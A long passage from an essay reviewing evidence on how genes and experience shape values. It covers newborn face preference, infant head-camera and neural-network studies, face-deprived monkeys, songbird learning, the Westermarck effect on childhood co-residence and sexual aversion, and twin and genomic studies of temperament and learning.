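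Other researchers doubt that newborns have a face detector at all. One rival theory is that newborns prefer any shape with more features in its upper half, as faces have. Newborns do look longer at these top-heavy patterns even when they aren't faces. By three months this preference has gone and babies favour only faces, a change that *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* attributes largely to experience. A preference for top-heavy patterns would need even less genetic information than a face detector, and it would still direct newborns to faces if most of the top-heavy things they see are faces.

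*Face Processing in Early Development* explains why mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic doesn't easily test the theories against each other. A masked face still has visible eyes, so Conspec should respond to it. It also remains top-heavy, unless the baby treats the upper edge of the mask as the bottom of the face.

Another objection is that newborns have usually seen some faces before anyone tests them, so they may have quickly learned to prefer faces. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, researchers showed the same pictures to babies and to newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. Both species turned towards a face more than towards visual noise with similar physical properties. Rapid learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the preference in chicks and, by analogy, in babies, though the two species may have different mechanisms.

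Researchers often describe the newborn's response to faces as a reflex. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* calls it "reflex-like", and *Fast Detector/First Responder* argues that structures below the cortex very probably control newborns' gaze, because the cortex is still immature. But reward circuits also lie partly below the cortex, so control from there could still involve reward. Looking time can't show whether it does, since a baby could keep looking because they enjoy the face or because something else holds their gaze.

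Making a baby work for the sight of a face is a better test. In 1992 Gail Walton and colleagues let babies aged 12 to 36 hours control a video image by sucking on a dummy. The babies sucked more to see their mother's face than a stranger's. Familiar faces therefore seem to be rewarding very early, but the mother's face may have become so through feeding and comfort. The result doesn't show that reward causes the first turn towards a face. Newborns could at first turn towards faces by reflex, and soon come to find them rewarding.

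### Fewer faces, more hands

Linda Smith's group at Indiana University fitted babies with small head cameras to find out what they see at home. *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith, 2015) analysed more than 72,000 images from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. Faces were in view for about 15 minutes of every waking hour for the youngest babies, but only 5 for the oldest. The faces belonged to few people, were close up and usually showed both eyes, especially for the youngest.

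*A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that newborns and two-year-olds have people in view equally often, but the two-year-olds see more hands. In more than 85% of images with hands, the hands were touching and moving an object. A child therefore sees many faces early on and many actions later.

The baby's body causes much of this change. Adults hold young babies close, which puts adult faces in front of them. *What have we learned about infant visual attention* explains that children who can control their posture and move around get more varied views, and that by nine months they look relatively little at their caregivers' faces. Genes that affect when a child sits or crawls could alter what the child sees, without any detector for faces or hands or any change in reward. But there is no evidence yet that ordinary differences in when children start to crawl produce lasting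 differences in values.

Head cameras record what is in front of a child but not where the child is looking. Eye trackers show that children direct only 2% to 12% of their visual attention to faces during short sessions with a parent, according to *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*, and the number of toys affects this share. The decline with age may also be less steady than home recordings suggest, since *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* found that the availability of faces during play changed unevenly. Twin studies of gaze are more direct evidence that genes influence where children look.

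In 2023 Saber Sheybani and colleagues trained artificial networks on head-camera videos from babies of different ages. Networks that began with the youngest babies' videos learned the most useful visual features, apparently because those scenes were simpler and changed more slowly. This suggests that a baby's limited movement might help its visual system develop. The networks received no reward for looking at anything, so the order of experience can affect learning without such a reward.

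### Hands and gaze from one cue

Hands are difficult to learn about because they change shape and often occupy little of the scene. The model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gets round this with its innate cue of one thing making another move, which they call a *mover event*. Hands cause many such events. The model then learns in three steps:

1. It collects images of whatever caused each mover event and learns what they have in common, which is mostly the appearance of hands.
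2. It learns where hands usually are in relation to the rest of the body, so it can find hands that are still or in unusual positions.
3. When a hand first touches an object, it assumes that the person is looking there. It uses this to label the person's face with a direction of gaze, and so learns to judge gaze from faces alone.

The starting cue can be quite unreliable. Suppose hands cause 70 of 100 mover events, and other things, such as balls, doors and pets, cause the other 30. The hands resemble each other more than the other things do, so a learner that searches for a common pattern will probably find hands. Ullman and colleagues reported that mover events worked better as a teaching signal than the alternatives they tried.

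The model uses no reward, but it is less clear that babies learn without it. A baby might also follow hands because they bring food and toys, and would then see many of the same images. Either reward or an innate motion detector could therefore lead to the concept of a hand.

More recent studies suggest that models can learn a lot from a child's recordings without a special cue for hands. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child's head camera and transcripts of what adults said. The network matched a word to the correct one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Xueyi Ke and colleagues examined the same network in 2025 and found internal units that had learned to recognise objects whose names were not in its vocabulary.

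This is good evidence against the claim that each concept needs its own innate detector. But the child had selected what the network saw by turning towards some things and away from others, and adults had chosen when to name them. A stronger test would be to let a simulated infant control its own camera, remove one orienting tendency at a time, and check which concepts it no longer learned.

### Monkeys raised without faces

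Experimenters can't hide faces from human babies, but in 2008 Yoichi Sugita reported an experiment in which infant macaques saw no faces for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys were then shown photographs, they preferred faces to other objects. After a month of seeing either human or monkey faces, they became good at telling apart only the faces of the species they had seen. An innate tendency seems to have drawn them to faces in general, while experience determined which faces they learned to distinguish.

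Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2017. They raised three macaques whose human carers wore welding masks, and scanned the animals' brains as they grew. Ordinary macaques develop *face patches*, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things, by about 200 days of age. The monkeys deprived of faces did not develop these patches, but they did develop areas that responded to other categories, including hands, and their basic map of the visual field was normal.

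Where the monkeys looked may explain this result. In eye tracking, ordinary infants looked mainly at faces even before they had face patches, whereas the deprived monkeys looked more at hands. Arcaro and colleagues propose that animals look at what matters in their surroundings, and that what they look at shapes their cortex. On this account, the patches form in similar places in different animals because the visual map is present at birth, and faces and hands tend to fall on predictable parts of it.

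The two experiments produced different results on whether monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces. Sugita's monkeys chose between photographs, whereas Arcaro's looked freely at scenes in which faces competed with hands. A weak innate bias could appear in the first test but be outweighed by a learned interest in hands in the second. The later study had only three deprived monkeys, so differences between individuals could also have contributed.

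The monkeys' interest in hands gives the reward account some support. Hands brought them milk and handled their toys, so the monkeys could have learned to value the sight of hands and therefore looked at them more. If so, an ordinary innate reward for food guided their attention, which then shaped the visual cortex. An innate attraction to small moving things would also explain their interest in hands. Putting the milk in a dispenser, so that hands moved as before but brought no food, would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the missing face patches show that the monkeys lacked a normal way of processing faces, not that they valued other monkeys less.

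### Songbirds that practise

A young male zebra finch generates far more of its own experience than a duck embryo does. *Vocal learning in animals and humans* reports that zebra finches that live with their parents learn precise copies of their father's song, often with the notes in the same order. The bird uses the memorised song as a *template*. It begins with a soft, variable babble and changes its notes over weeks until they match the template, and it has to hear itself to do this. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi showed that white-crowned sparrows never learned to sing an adult's song they had heard if they were deafened before practising it.

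Reward, or something very like it, drives this practice. The dopamine signals that Asterisk describes come from experiments such as a 2016 study in which Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played noise over one syllable of a finch's song about half the time. Dopamine neurons became less active after the noise and more active when the expected noise did not come, much as they would when an expected drink is missing or an unexpected one arrives. In 2025 Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues found similar signals in young finches that were learning naturally. Dopamine rose after versions of a syllable closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its recent attempts had been.

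It is harder to tell whether a young bird babbles because singing feels good or because a motor circuit produces song without any reward. Dopamine is also involved in choosing a teacher, but perhaps not as a reward. In 2018 Masashi Tanaka and colleagues found that a live singing tutor activated dopamine neurons connected to a song area in the young bird's brain, and that blocking this signal prevented copying. Young finches don't usually copy a song from a loudspeaker, but they did when the researchers stimulated this pathway while the song played. The signal may make the tutor's song pleasant, or it may only cause the song area to store what the bird is hearing.

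Male zebra finches that grow up without hearing song develop an abnormal one, with long or noisy notes and an irregular rhythm. In 2009 Olga Fehér and colleagues used such males as tutors. Their pupils copied the abnormal song but made it slightly more like ordinary song. Those pupils tutored others, who changed it further in the same direction. After three or four generations the songs were close to those of wild birds, both in pairs kept in sound-proof boxes and in a colony started by an isolated male.

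A weak bias in each learner can therefore produce a large effect over generations. If each generation of pupils removed half of the remaining difference from wild song, only one-sixteenth of it would be left after four generations. The genome would not have to store the whole song, because the birds' own singing would supply most of what the next generation learned from.

The experiment does not show where the bias comes from. Some notes may be easier for a finch to sing or remember, or young birds may find wild-type notes more rewarding to hear. Researchers could test this by letting untutored finches press a key to hear either wild or isolate song. If the birds strongly preferred wild song before they had begun to sing, that would support the reward explanation. If they had no preference, a bias in memory or movement would be more likely.

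## Natural experiments on childhood co-residence and sexual aversion

Most people find the idea of sex with a brother or sister disgusting. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck suggested that this feeling comes from growing up together rather than from being related, so unrelated children who share a home should develop it too. He thought natural selection had favoured this *Westermarck effect* because children whose parents are close relatives tend to be less healthy.

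As a rule for development, the effect has four parts:

- A cue: living with another child, or seeing one's mother care for that child as a baby.
- An age window: the years in which the cue counts.
- A stored estimate of how closely related that particular person is.
- An output: sexual aversion to that person and, on some accounts, more willingness to help them.

Imprinting gives a chick a lasting attachment to an object that its genes could not have specified. The Westermarck effect would similarly give a person a lasting sexual aversion to a particular childhood companion. Researchers can't ethically assign children to homes to test this, but several societies have raised unrelated children together for other reasons.

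### Brides who grew up with their husbands

Until the mid-twentieth century, many Chinese and Taiwanese families could find a wife for a son in two ways. In a "major" marriage, the couple usually met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, the family adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her to marry the son. In many cases her future mother-in-law breastfed her. In *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, Wolf (1970) used household registers from Taiwan to show that women who married a childhood companion had fewer children and were more likely to divorce or have affairs.

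The anthropologist Arthur Wolf reconstructed about 20,000 marriages. In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, he reports that brides adopted at an early age had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. The table covers only minor marriages. It gives births per 1,000 years of marriage between the ages of 15 and 45, along with Wolf's combined index of sexual aversion, which subtracts five births from that figure for every divorce.

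| Bride's age at adoption | Births | Births, adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 2 | 210 | 159 |
| 4 | 238 | 176 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 8 | 242 | 222 |
| 10 | 265 | 220 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |
| 14 | 290 | 268 |

*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reviews several other possible explanations. Gregory Leavitt points out that families often treated adopted brides harshly and favoured their sons, so the girls may have resented their future husbands. People also ridiculed minor marriages. Dwight Read adds that the children grew up as brother and sister and learned otherwise only shortly before they were due to consummate the marriage, so they may have felt they were breaking the incest taboo. Families also chose which kind of marriage to arrange, and those that adopted a bride may have differed from others in ways that affected fertility.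 *Who Married How?* (Wang, Kok and Chuang, 2008) describes a complex mixture of parental motives.

Low status can't easily explain the pattern in the table, because brides adopted as babies had 36% fewer births than those adopted at 14, even though all the marriages were minor ones. Harsh treatment is a better explanation, since girls who arrived earlier would have suffered it for longer, but the roughly 5% of brides who joined the family before their husband was born are evidence against it. Wolf's figures imply that girls adopted between the ages of three and five had about 177 births per 1,000 years of marriage if their husband was not yet born, and about 230 if he was already born. Both groups moved at the same ages, so the difference seems to depend on whether the boy had known his bride since birth.

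Parents' fertility may bias this comparison too, because some couples adopted a girl early out of worry about whether they would have a son, and the sons of less fertile parents may have had fewer children themselves. The comparison also doesn't answer Read's objection, since a boy who had always known a girl would be especially likely to think of her as a sister.

There is much less evidence from Lebanon, but it suggests the same conclusion. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) describes Justine McCabe's study of one village where some men married their father's brother's daughter. These cousins often grew up in close contact. Their marriages produced 23% fewer children than other marriages and were four times as likely to end in divorce. However, because the cousins were related, failed pregnancies might account for some of the difference in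 births.

Couples in both places still had more than four children on average. Childhood contact may have reduced their sexual interest in each other but didn't remove it, so "aversion" may be too strong a word.

### Whose age matters?

Wolf found that the husband's age when his bride arrived made little difference, as long as she was a baby and he was under eight. When the husband was the baby and the bride was a small child, fertility was almost as low. Wolf concluded that the effect depends on the younger partner's age when the two first meet, and that it is strongest before age three and continues to about age ten.

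If only the wife's age mattered in most of these marriages, the aversion would seem to be mainly hers. But Wolf doubted that wives, who had very little power in these families, could have refused their husbands or obtained a divorce unless the husbands felt the aversion too.

One of Wolf's proposed solutions is that a young child becomes attached to an older one, who responds by caring for the child, and that the attachment and the caring both inhibit sexual interest. Another, from the anthropologist Hill Gates, is that children breastfed by the same woman come to smell alike. A third possibility is that a boy of any age who sees his mother nursing a baby girl comes to treat her as a sister, so his aversion would depend on how old she was when she arrived.

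The table also doesn't prove an early window. A girl adopted at birth had lived with her husband for longer by the time they married than a girl adopted at ten, so the number of years together might be what matters. The first few years seem to count for more, since births rise by 53 between adoption before age one and adoption at four, but by only 52 over the next ten years. This could be because the brain is more sensitive at that age, or because mothers nurse babies and not older children.

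### Classmates on the kibbutz

Israeli kibbutzim, collective farming communities, once raised children in groups of about the same age. The children ate, bathed and slept in a communal house and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. In 1971 Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up in this system. The abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* reports no marriages within a peer group. Later accounts report 14 such marriages, but none of those couples had spent all of their first six years together.

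Shepher calculated that about 4% of marriages, or roughly 110, should have been between peers. But John Hartung reanalysed the data and found that the actual number was close to the number expected given how many other partners were available. Most young people left for military service before they married, and met many others there.

Shepher also believed that parents approved of marriages between peers, but his evidence was one parent's joke, and several earlier researchers had described strong disapproval of sex within the group. Marriage records therefore can't show whether peers lacked interest in each other or were interested but had reasons not to act on it.

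Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim, all of whom had spent at least their first six years in a communal peer group.

| Strongest feeling towards any peer of the opposite sex | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Strong attraction | 33% |
| Moderate attraction | 20% |
| Indifference | 43% |
| Aversion | 3% |

Only three of the 60 reported consensual intercourse with a peer. Half said they had not wanted to damage the group, and a quarter said they had feared rejection by someone they would have to keep living with. One woman had a relationship with a former classmate only after both had left the army and were in New York, and it ended when they returned to Israel. Another recalled teachers warning that sex would lead to an abortion and then childlessness.

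These interviews are strong evidence that growing up together doesn't reliably cause disgust, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. Shor and Simchai counted someone as attracted if they had felt drawn to even one peer, and the average interviewee had about six opposite-sex peers. If interviewees had about an 11% chance of being attracted to each of them, half would report an attraction. Without a similar figure for people they met later, it's hard to know whether 11% is low.

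Shor and Simchai argue that social cohesion explains much of the variation in attraction. People from close-knit groups were far less likely to report attraction, as were women and people who grew up in kibbutzim with stricter attitudes to sex. The effect of strict attitudes supports a social explanation, but the effect of cohesion is more ambiguous. Interviewees often described members of close-knit groups as being like siblings, so cohesion may partly measure the close childhood contact that Westermarck thought caused the aversion.

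Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell criticized the study, suggesting that many of the younger interviewees had grown up with much more family contact than earlier generations. Shor and Simchai (2012), in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim*, replied that they had excluded anyone who slept at home during the first six years. Other critics worried that people might exaggerate past attractions to please an interviewer. Shor and Simchai think under-reporting is more likely, since kibbutz society frowned on such feelings.

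In 2012 Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel published surveys of 49 people raised on kibbutzim, and concluded that living together creates sexual aversion. Shor points out that the result held only for men. Women found the idea of sex with a male peer more appealing the longer they had lived with him. Men's average ratings were only slightly negative, at about −2 and −1 on a scale from −10 to 10, and could be negative despite attraction to one or two people. Participants also reported their present feelings, often many years after the group had dispersed.

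### Two ways to recognise a sibling

Siblings in ordinary families differ in how long they live together, which provides another kind of test. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, asked 186 students to rank 19 acts, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were. They used moral judgements because people may be unwilling to admit to incestuous feelings.

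Students who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex judged sibling incest more harshly, with a correlation of 0.29 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Time spent living with a sibling of the same sex had almost no correlation with these judgments (0.01), so growing up in a stable or traditional family is unlikely to explain the link. Among the 13 students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step or adoptive, the correlation was 0.61, though a group that small gives a very imprecise estimate. Time spent living together accounts for only about 8% of the variation in moral views about incest across the full sample, so it can't be the main influence on them.

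Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, extended the work to more than 600 people and proposed that people use two cues to recognize siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen this for an older one, so has to rely on how long they live together. They suggested that the brain combines these cues into a single estimate of kinship for each person, which affects both sexual aversion and willingness to help.

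If so, years of living together should matter mainly when the stronger cue is missing. The table gives the correlation between those years and each outcome.

| Outcome | Mother's care not seen | Mother's care seen |
|---|---|---|
| Favours done and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
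| Disgust at kissing or sex, men only | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Helping siblings and aversion to sex with them follow the same pattern, which is good evidence that they have a common cause. Whether that cause is seeing the mother care for the sibling is less certain. The researchers didn't ask participants what they had seen, but assumed they had seen this care if they had lived with the sibling from birth and were sure they had the same mother. Families that meet both conditions may differ from others in many ways.

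Beliefs about kinship influenced sexual aversion less than Lieberman and colleagues would have expected if the aversion were purely cultural. People felt more sexual disgust towards an older step or adoptive sibling the longer they had lived together, even though they knew they were not related. But that comparison included only 16 pairs. Younger siblings' beliefs about kinship predicted helping better than years of living together did, once each was adjusted for the other.

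Six later studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina supported both cues as predictors of helping siblings, and found no effect of seeing one's father care for a baby. These results give some support to the idea of a stored kinship estimate, but they don't test sexual aversion. A Canadian study by Bevc and Silverman did look at sexual behaviour, and its results were mixed. Siblings who had been apart for at least a year before age four were more likely to have had intercourse with each other, but no more likely to have had other kinds of sexual contact.

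### Can the two cues explain the kibbutz?

Children raised on kibbutzim didn't see their own mothers caring for their peers, so some defenders of the Westermarck effect argue that they lacked the main cue for treating those peers as siblings. This might explain why people raised on kibbutzim judge sex between siblings much more harshly than sex between classmates. On Lieberman and Lobel's scale, from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), the averages were 3.8 for siblings and 8.9 for classmates.

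The reply is only partly convincing. The 2007 results suggest that living together for 14 to 18 years has about the same effect as seeing one's mother care for the other child. Many kibbutz peers lived together for that long, so they should have felt about as much aversion as siblings do, yet only two of Shor and Simchai's 60 interviewees reported it. Perhaps living together causes aversion only if the children also share parents, but that would add a new condition to the theory.

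Shor points out that kibbutz siblings saw less of each other than classmates did, and probably rarely saw their mother caring for a new baby. Their strong sexual aversion to each other therefore suggests that the incest taboo matters a great deal. Rantala (2011) calls the human evidence fairly weak and suggests that early contact alone doesn't abolish desire, because the mind uses several cues to kinship. Overall, the evidence seems to suggest that growing up together modestly reduces sexual interest, and that taboo and social pressure often turn this lower interest into avoidance.

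### An aversion to one particular person

Suppose there is such an effect, even a modest one. Lieberman and colleagues propose that the kinship estimate lowers a second number, the sexual value of a particular person. In a toy version:

sexual value = appeal − 10K

The kinship estimate, K, is 1 if you saw your mother care for the person as a baby. Otherwise, it is the number of childhood years you lived together divided by 16, capped at 1.

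Lena lived with Tom for 12 years of her childhood and met Sam as an adult. Rosa lived with Sam for 12 years of hers and met Tom as an adult. Both men have an appeal of 6, and neither woman saw either man when he was a baby.

| | K for Tom | Value of Tom | K for Sam | Value of Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.75 | −1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Rosa | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

As with Mira and Noor, a narrow reward function can't produce these values directly, because the two women differ only in their histories. Ordinary learning could still produce the difference, but the simple learning rule seems to predict the wrong result. A childhood companion usually brings play and comfort, so Lena should have learned to value Tom highly. A single value for Tom also can't make her both more willing to help him and less willing to kiss him. She could have a separate value for kissing him, but she has never tried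 it, so she has had no bad experience to learn from.

The bad experience could come from other people's scolding or ridicule, which is roughly the explanation that stresses taboo. Shor also mentions habituation, the fading of a response to something familiar. Both explanations fit a reward function that makes disapproval unpleasant and novelty pleasant. Neither easily explains why years of living together should matter less for people who had seen their mother care for the sibling, although that result depends on an indirect measure.

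A defender of the reward account has to add the stored estimate K to the reward function, so that thoughts of sex with someone are unpleasant in proportion to that person's K. This is a wide reward function, but it could still be compact. The genome would need to specify the cues, how they change K, and what K does, but not any names or faces. If Lena knows 200 people, her brain has to hold 200 estimates, but it learns them from experience.

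The full instructions would have to be longer, however. "Your mother is caring for a baby" requires the child to know who its mother is, and K has to become attached to a learned idea of Tom that has no fixed place in the brain. Byrnes's learned predictors could do this. The sight of a mother nursing would trigger an innate kinship signal, which would become linked to whichever person the child was attending to. There would be two stages, as in Cannell's account of jealousy, because the child must first learn to recognise its mother.

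Lieberman and colleagues argue that children could not learn for themselves which cues predict relatedness, because they would first need to know who their relatives were. This supports innate cues only if nobody tells children who their relatives are, and adults nearly always do. The evidence for an innate rule therefore comes mainly from the few cases in which living together conflicts with explicit beliefs about who is related.

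None of these studies compares people with different genes, so they can't show that anyone inherits a stronger or weaker form of the rule. If people did, two people with the same childhood and the same innate sense of disgust could grow up to feel differently about the same companion, for example because one had a gene that made K rise more slowly. Whether such a gene would count as acting outside reward depends on whether K is part of the reward function or part of what the person has learned, and the existing data fit both.

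Developmental timing matters whether the aversion forms during an early window or builds up with the number of years lived together. In the 2007 study, total years together generally predicted feelings better than the age at which living together began, which counts against a short early window. But the two measures were so closely correlated that the study could not fully separate their effects. A better test would compare step-siblings who lived together from birth to age ten with others who did so from eight to eighteen. Even if both groups felt the same, the buildup would have to slow down or stop at some point in adulthood, because otherwise every long marriage would produce the same aversion.

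## Twin and genomic studies of temperament, attention and learning parameters

Unlike the research on childhood companions, twin studies compare people with different genes. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason.

### Two correlations and a heritability

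In *Infants’ looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation*, Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues (2023) tested 536 five-month-old twins. Each infant saw sets of five pictures, one of them a face, and an eye tracker recorded the share of looking time spent on the face. This share correlated at 0.46 between identical twins and 0.21 between fraternal twins.

The simplest twin model splits the differences between people into three parts:

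- A, the part that goes with genes whose effects simply add up. This is the heritability.
- C, the part due to surroundings that make twins alike, such as family income.
- E, the part due to everything that makes twins differ, including luck and measurement error.

Identical twins share all of A and C, so their correlation should be A + C. For fraternal twins it should be A/2 + C. The difference between the two correlations is therefore half of A:

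A = 2 × (0.46 − 0.21) = 0.50

C = 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04

E = 1 − 0.46 = 0.54

A share can't be negative, so C is probably close to zero. Portugal and colleagues left C out of their full model, which gave a heritability of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.57).

The twin method assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike just because they know the twins are identical. Byrnes's essay *Heritability* (2025) mentions testing this by studying twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical. Such tests generally support the assumption. The assumption still holds if parents treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike. If genes make a child strong-willed, and this makes the parents stricter, any lasting effect of the strictness counts as genetic.

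### What heritability can't show

Genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, because most of the differences come from accidents. Similarly, if nearly all newborns liked sugar equally, that liking could have a heritability near zero and still be an innate reward. Moore and Shenk (2016) make the same point about eye colour, whose heritability describes how far DNA accounts for differences within a group but not how DNA produces the colour.

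High heritability doesn't show how genes affect a trait. Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society starves and bullies children with red hair. Genes for red hair would then correlate with low test scores, even though they don't act on the brain.

Genes could affect temperament indirectly. A reader of Byrnes's essay *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* suggested that someone whose genes make them small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn to be more anxious. This could happen even if that person's reward function and learning rate were ordinary.

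### Temperament and measured values

*Behavioural inhibition* is a young child's tendency to hang back from unfamiliar people and things. In 1994 Lisabeth DiLalla and colleagues observed 157 pairs of two-year-old twins among children they didn't know. The correlation in inhibition was about 0.8 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, which implies a heritability of roughly 0.6.

*Effortful control* is the ability to hold back an impulse and do something less tempting. Shinji Yamagata and colleagues (2005) measured it by questionnaire in 450 Japanese twins aged 17 to 32 and estimated its heritability at 0.49. Yayouk Willems and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of self-control, a closely related trait, in more than 30,000 twins. The correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.28 between fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.60, though the estimate depended on who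 rated the twins.

Values show a similar pattern. In 1992 Lauren Keller and colleagues asked 43 pairs of twins who had grown up in different homes how much they wanted things like status, safety and achievement from a job. On average, genes accounted for about 40% of the differences in their answers. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined nine studies of political attitudes that covered over 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies. They found genetic influence on every measure except a question that used the words "Left–Right".

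Miller is therefore right that values are heritable, but none of these results favours one route from genes to values over another. An inhibited child might find strangers unpleasant, notice them more, or learn too much from one bad encounter. In *Beyond Heritability* (2009), Johnson, Turkheimer and colleagues, all twin researchers, saw little need for more heritability estimates of single traits.

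### Where toddlers look

Studies of gaze are more informative about how genes shape values, because gaze selects what a child learns from. For *Infant viewing of social scenes is under genetic control and is atypical in autism*, Constantino, Kennon-McGill and colleagues (2017) showed videos of caregivers and playing children to 41 pairs of identical twins and 42 pairs of fraternal twins, aged about 21 months. The table gives the correlation within pairs.

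| Share of time spent | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at eyes | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Looking at mouths | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Looking at objects or background | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Keeping their gaze steadily on the screen | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Fifteen months later, the correlations for looking at eyes were 0.93 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. Identical twins also tended to move their eyes at the same moments. When one began an eye movement, the other was 21% more likely than usual to begin one within about 17 milliseconds.

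The simple formula gives a heritability of 2 × (0.91 − 0.35) = 1.12 for looking at eyes, which is above the maximum of 1. This may be due to chance, because with 42 pairs the true fraternal correlation could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.59. Or the genes involved may work in combination, so that sharing half of them produces much less than half the resemblance. An outside researcher told The Transmitter that the study needed repeating in a larger sample. The larger Swedish project behind the face study has since estimated the heritability of preferring eyes to mouths at 0.57, though in five-month-olds.

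Constantino and colleagues also checked whether the twins looked alike at the videos only because they had seen the same images. Each twin had seen some videos that the other had not, and identical twins still resembled each other when the researchers compared only those. They concluded that genes probably affect how children seek and value social information. Reward could explain this result, since some toddlers may enjoy looking at eyes more than others do. But an inherited habit of scanning the upper part of a face could also make twins look at different videos in similar ways. Differences in vision could matter too, because genes account for about half the variation in several basic visual abilities, according to *The developing visual system*, a 2025 review.

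The Swedish study tried to separate reflex from interest by also recording which picture each infant looked at first. Looking at the face first had a heritability of only 0.19, compared with 0.46 for total time spent looking at the face. The low heritability may reflect poor measurement rather than a reflex that hardly varies between infants. Each infant completed only about six trials, and if every infant had the same 30% chance of looking at the face first, luck alone would have produced about as much variation as the researchers observed.

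Studies so far have mostly found that different measures of social attention don't go together. They should go together if genes affected gaze by making people more or less rewarding in general. Portugal and colleagues found no clear overlap between the genes associated with preferring faces to objects and those associated with preferring eyes to mouths. *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures* (Viktorsson and Astor, 2026) tested 50 ten-month-olds and found no significant correlation between either preference and the tendency to follow another person's gaze. A sample that small would miss a correlation of 0.26, which an earlier study found between two such measures, more than half the time. *Dissociable genetic influences on eye movements during abstract versus naturalistic social scene* (Portugal, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that the genetic influences on the length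 of infants' fixations differed partly between videos of people and scrambled versions of the same videos. These results count slightly against a single inherited "social reward" as the explanation, although separate rewards for eyes and for faces would still fit.

There is very little evidence that these differences in gaze affect what people later value. Infants who looked more at faces at five months understood more words at 14 months, but face preference explained only 1.8% of the variation in vocabulary.

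### Patience and risk

Andrey Anokhin and colleagues (2011) offered 744 adolescent twins a choice between seven dollars at once and ten dollars in a week. This measured *delay discounting*, the everyday counterpart of the learning rule's discount factor. The heritability of the choice was 0.30 at age 12 and 0.51 at age 14. Such choices also depend on how much a teenager needs the money and whether they trust the researcher to send it.

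Genome-wide association studies test millions of common DNA variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. In 2018 Sandra Sanchez-Roige and colleagues studied delay discounting in 23,217 adults and found one region of the genome linked to it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Common variants together explained about 12% of the differences between people. In 2025 a group led by Hayley Thorpe studied 134,935 people and found 11 regions.

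Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) studied risk tolerance in an even larger sample of over a million people, most of whom had answered a question about how willing they were to take risks. They found 99 regions of the genome associated with risk tolerance, but no single variant explained more than 0.02% of the differences between people.

Genome-wide estimates of heritability are usually far below twin estimates. Ted Schwaba and colleagues (2025) found that common variants explain between 4.8% and 9.3% of the variation in each of five major personality traits, whereas twin studies typically give about 40%. Byrnes thinks most of the gap for personality comes from genes that work in combination. Inherited learning settings could produce such combinations. For example, Otto's tendency to notice plums had a lasting effect only because he also explored very little. But genes for reward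 could combine in similar ways, so the gap isn't evidence for either route.

### Dopamine genes in small samples

Some early studies seemed to find individual genes for learning parameters. In 2007 Tilmann Klein and colleagues reported that men with a variant linked to fewer dopamine D2 receptors learned less from negative feedback. That year Michael Frank and colleagues also linked three dopamine-related genes to three aspects of learning: learning from good outcomes, learning from bad ones, and adjusting quickly after a mistake. If these findings were reliable, they would be ideal examples of genes shaping values other than through reward.

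Klein's study had 26 participants and Frank's had 69. A study of 26 people has an 80% chance of detecting a variant only if the variant explains about 28% of the differences between them. That is more than a thousand times the largest effect that Karlsson Linnér and colleagues found for risk tolerance. A study would need about 39,000 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.02%, even if it tested only one variant. Variants might have larger effects on performance in a learning task than on answers to a question about risk, because the task may be closer to the biology, but effects a thousand times larger seem very unlikely.

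The risk study also checked the genes that earlier researchers had proposed, including dopamine genes, and found no sign that they mattered more than other genes. Common differences in a few dopamine genes therefore probably explain very little of why people learn differently, although this result doesn't rule out a role for dopamine in learning.

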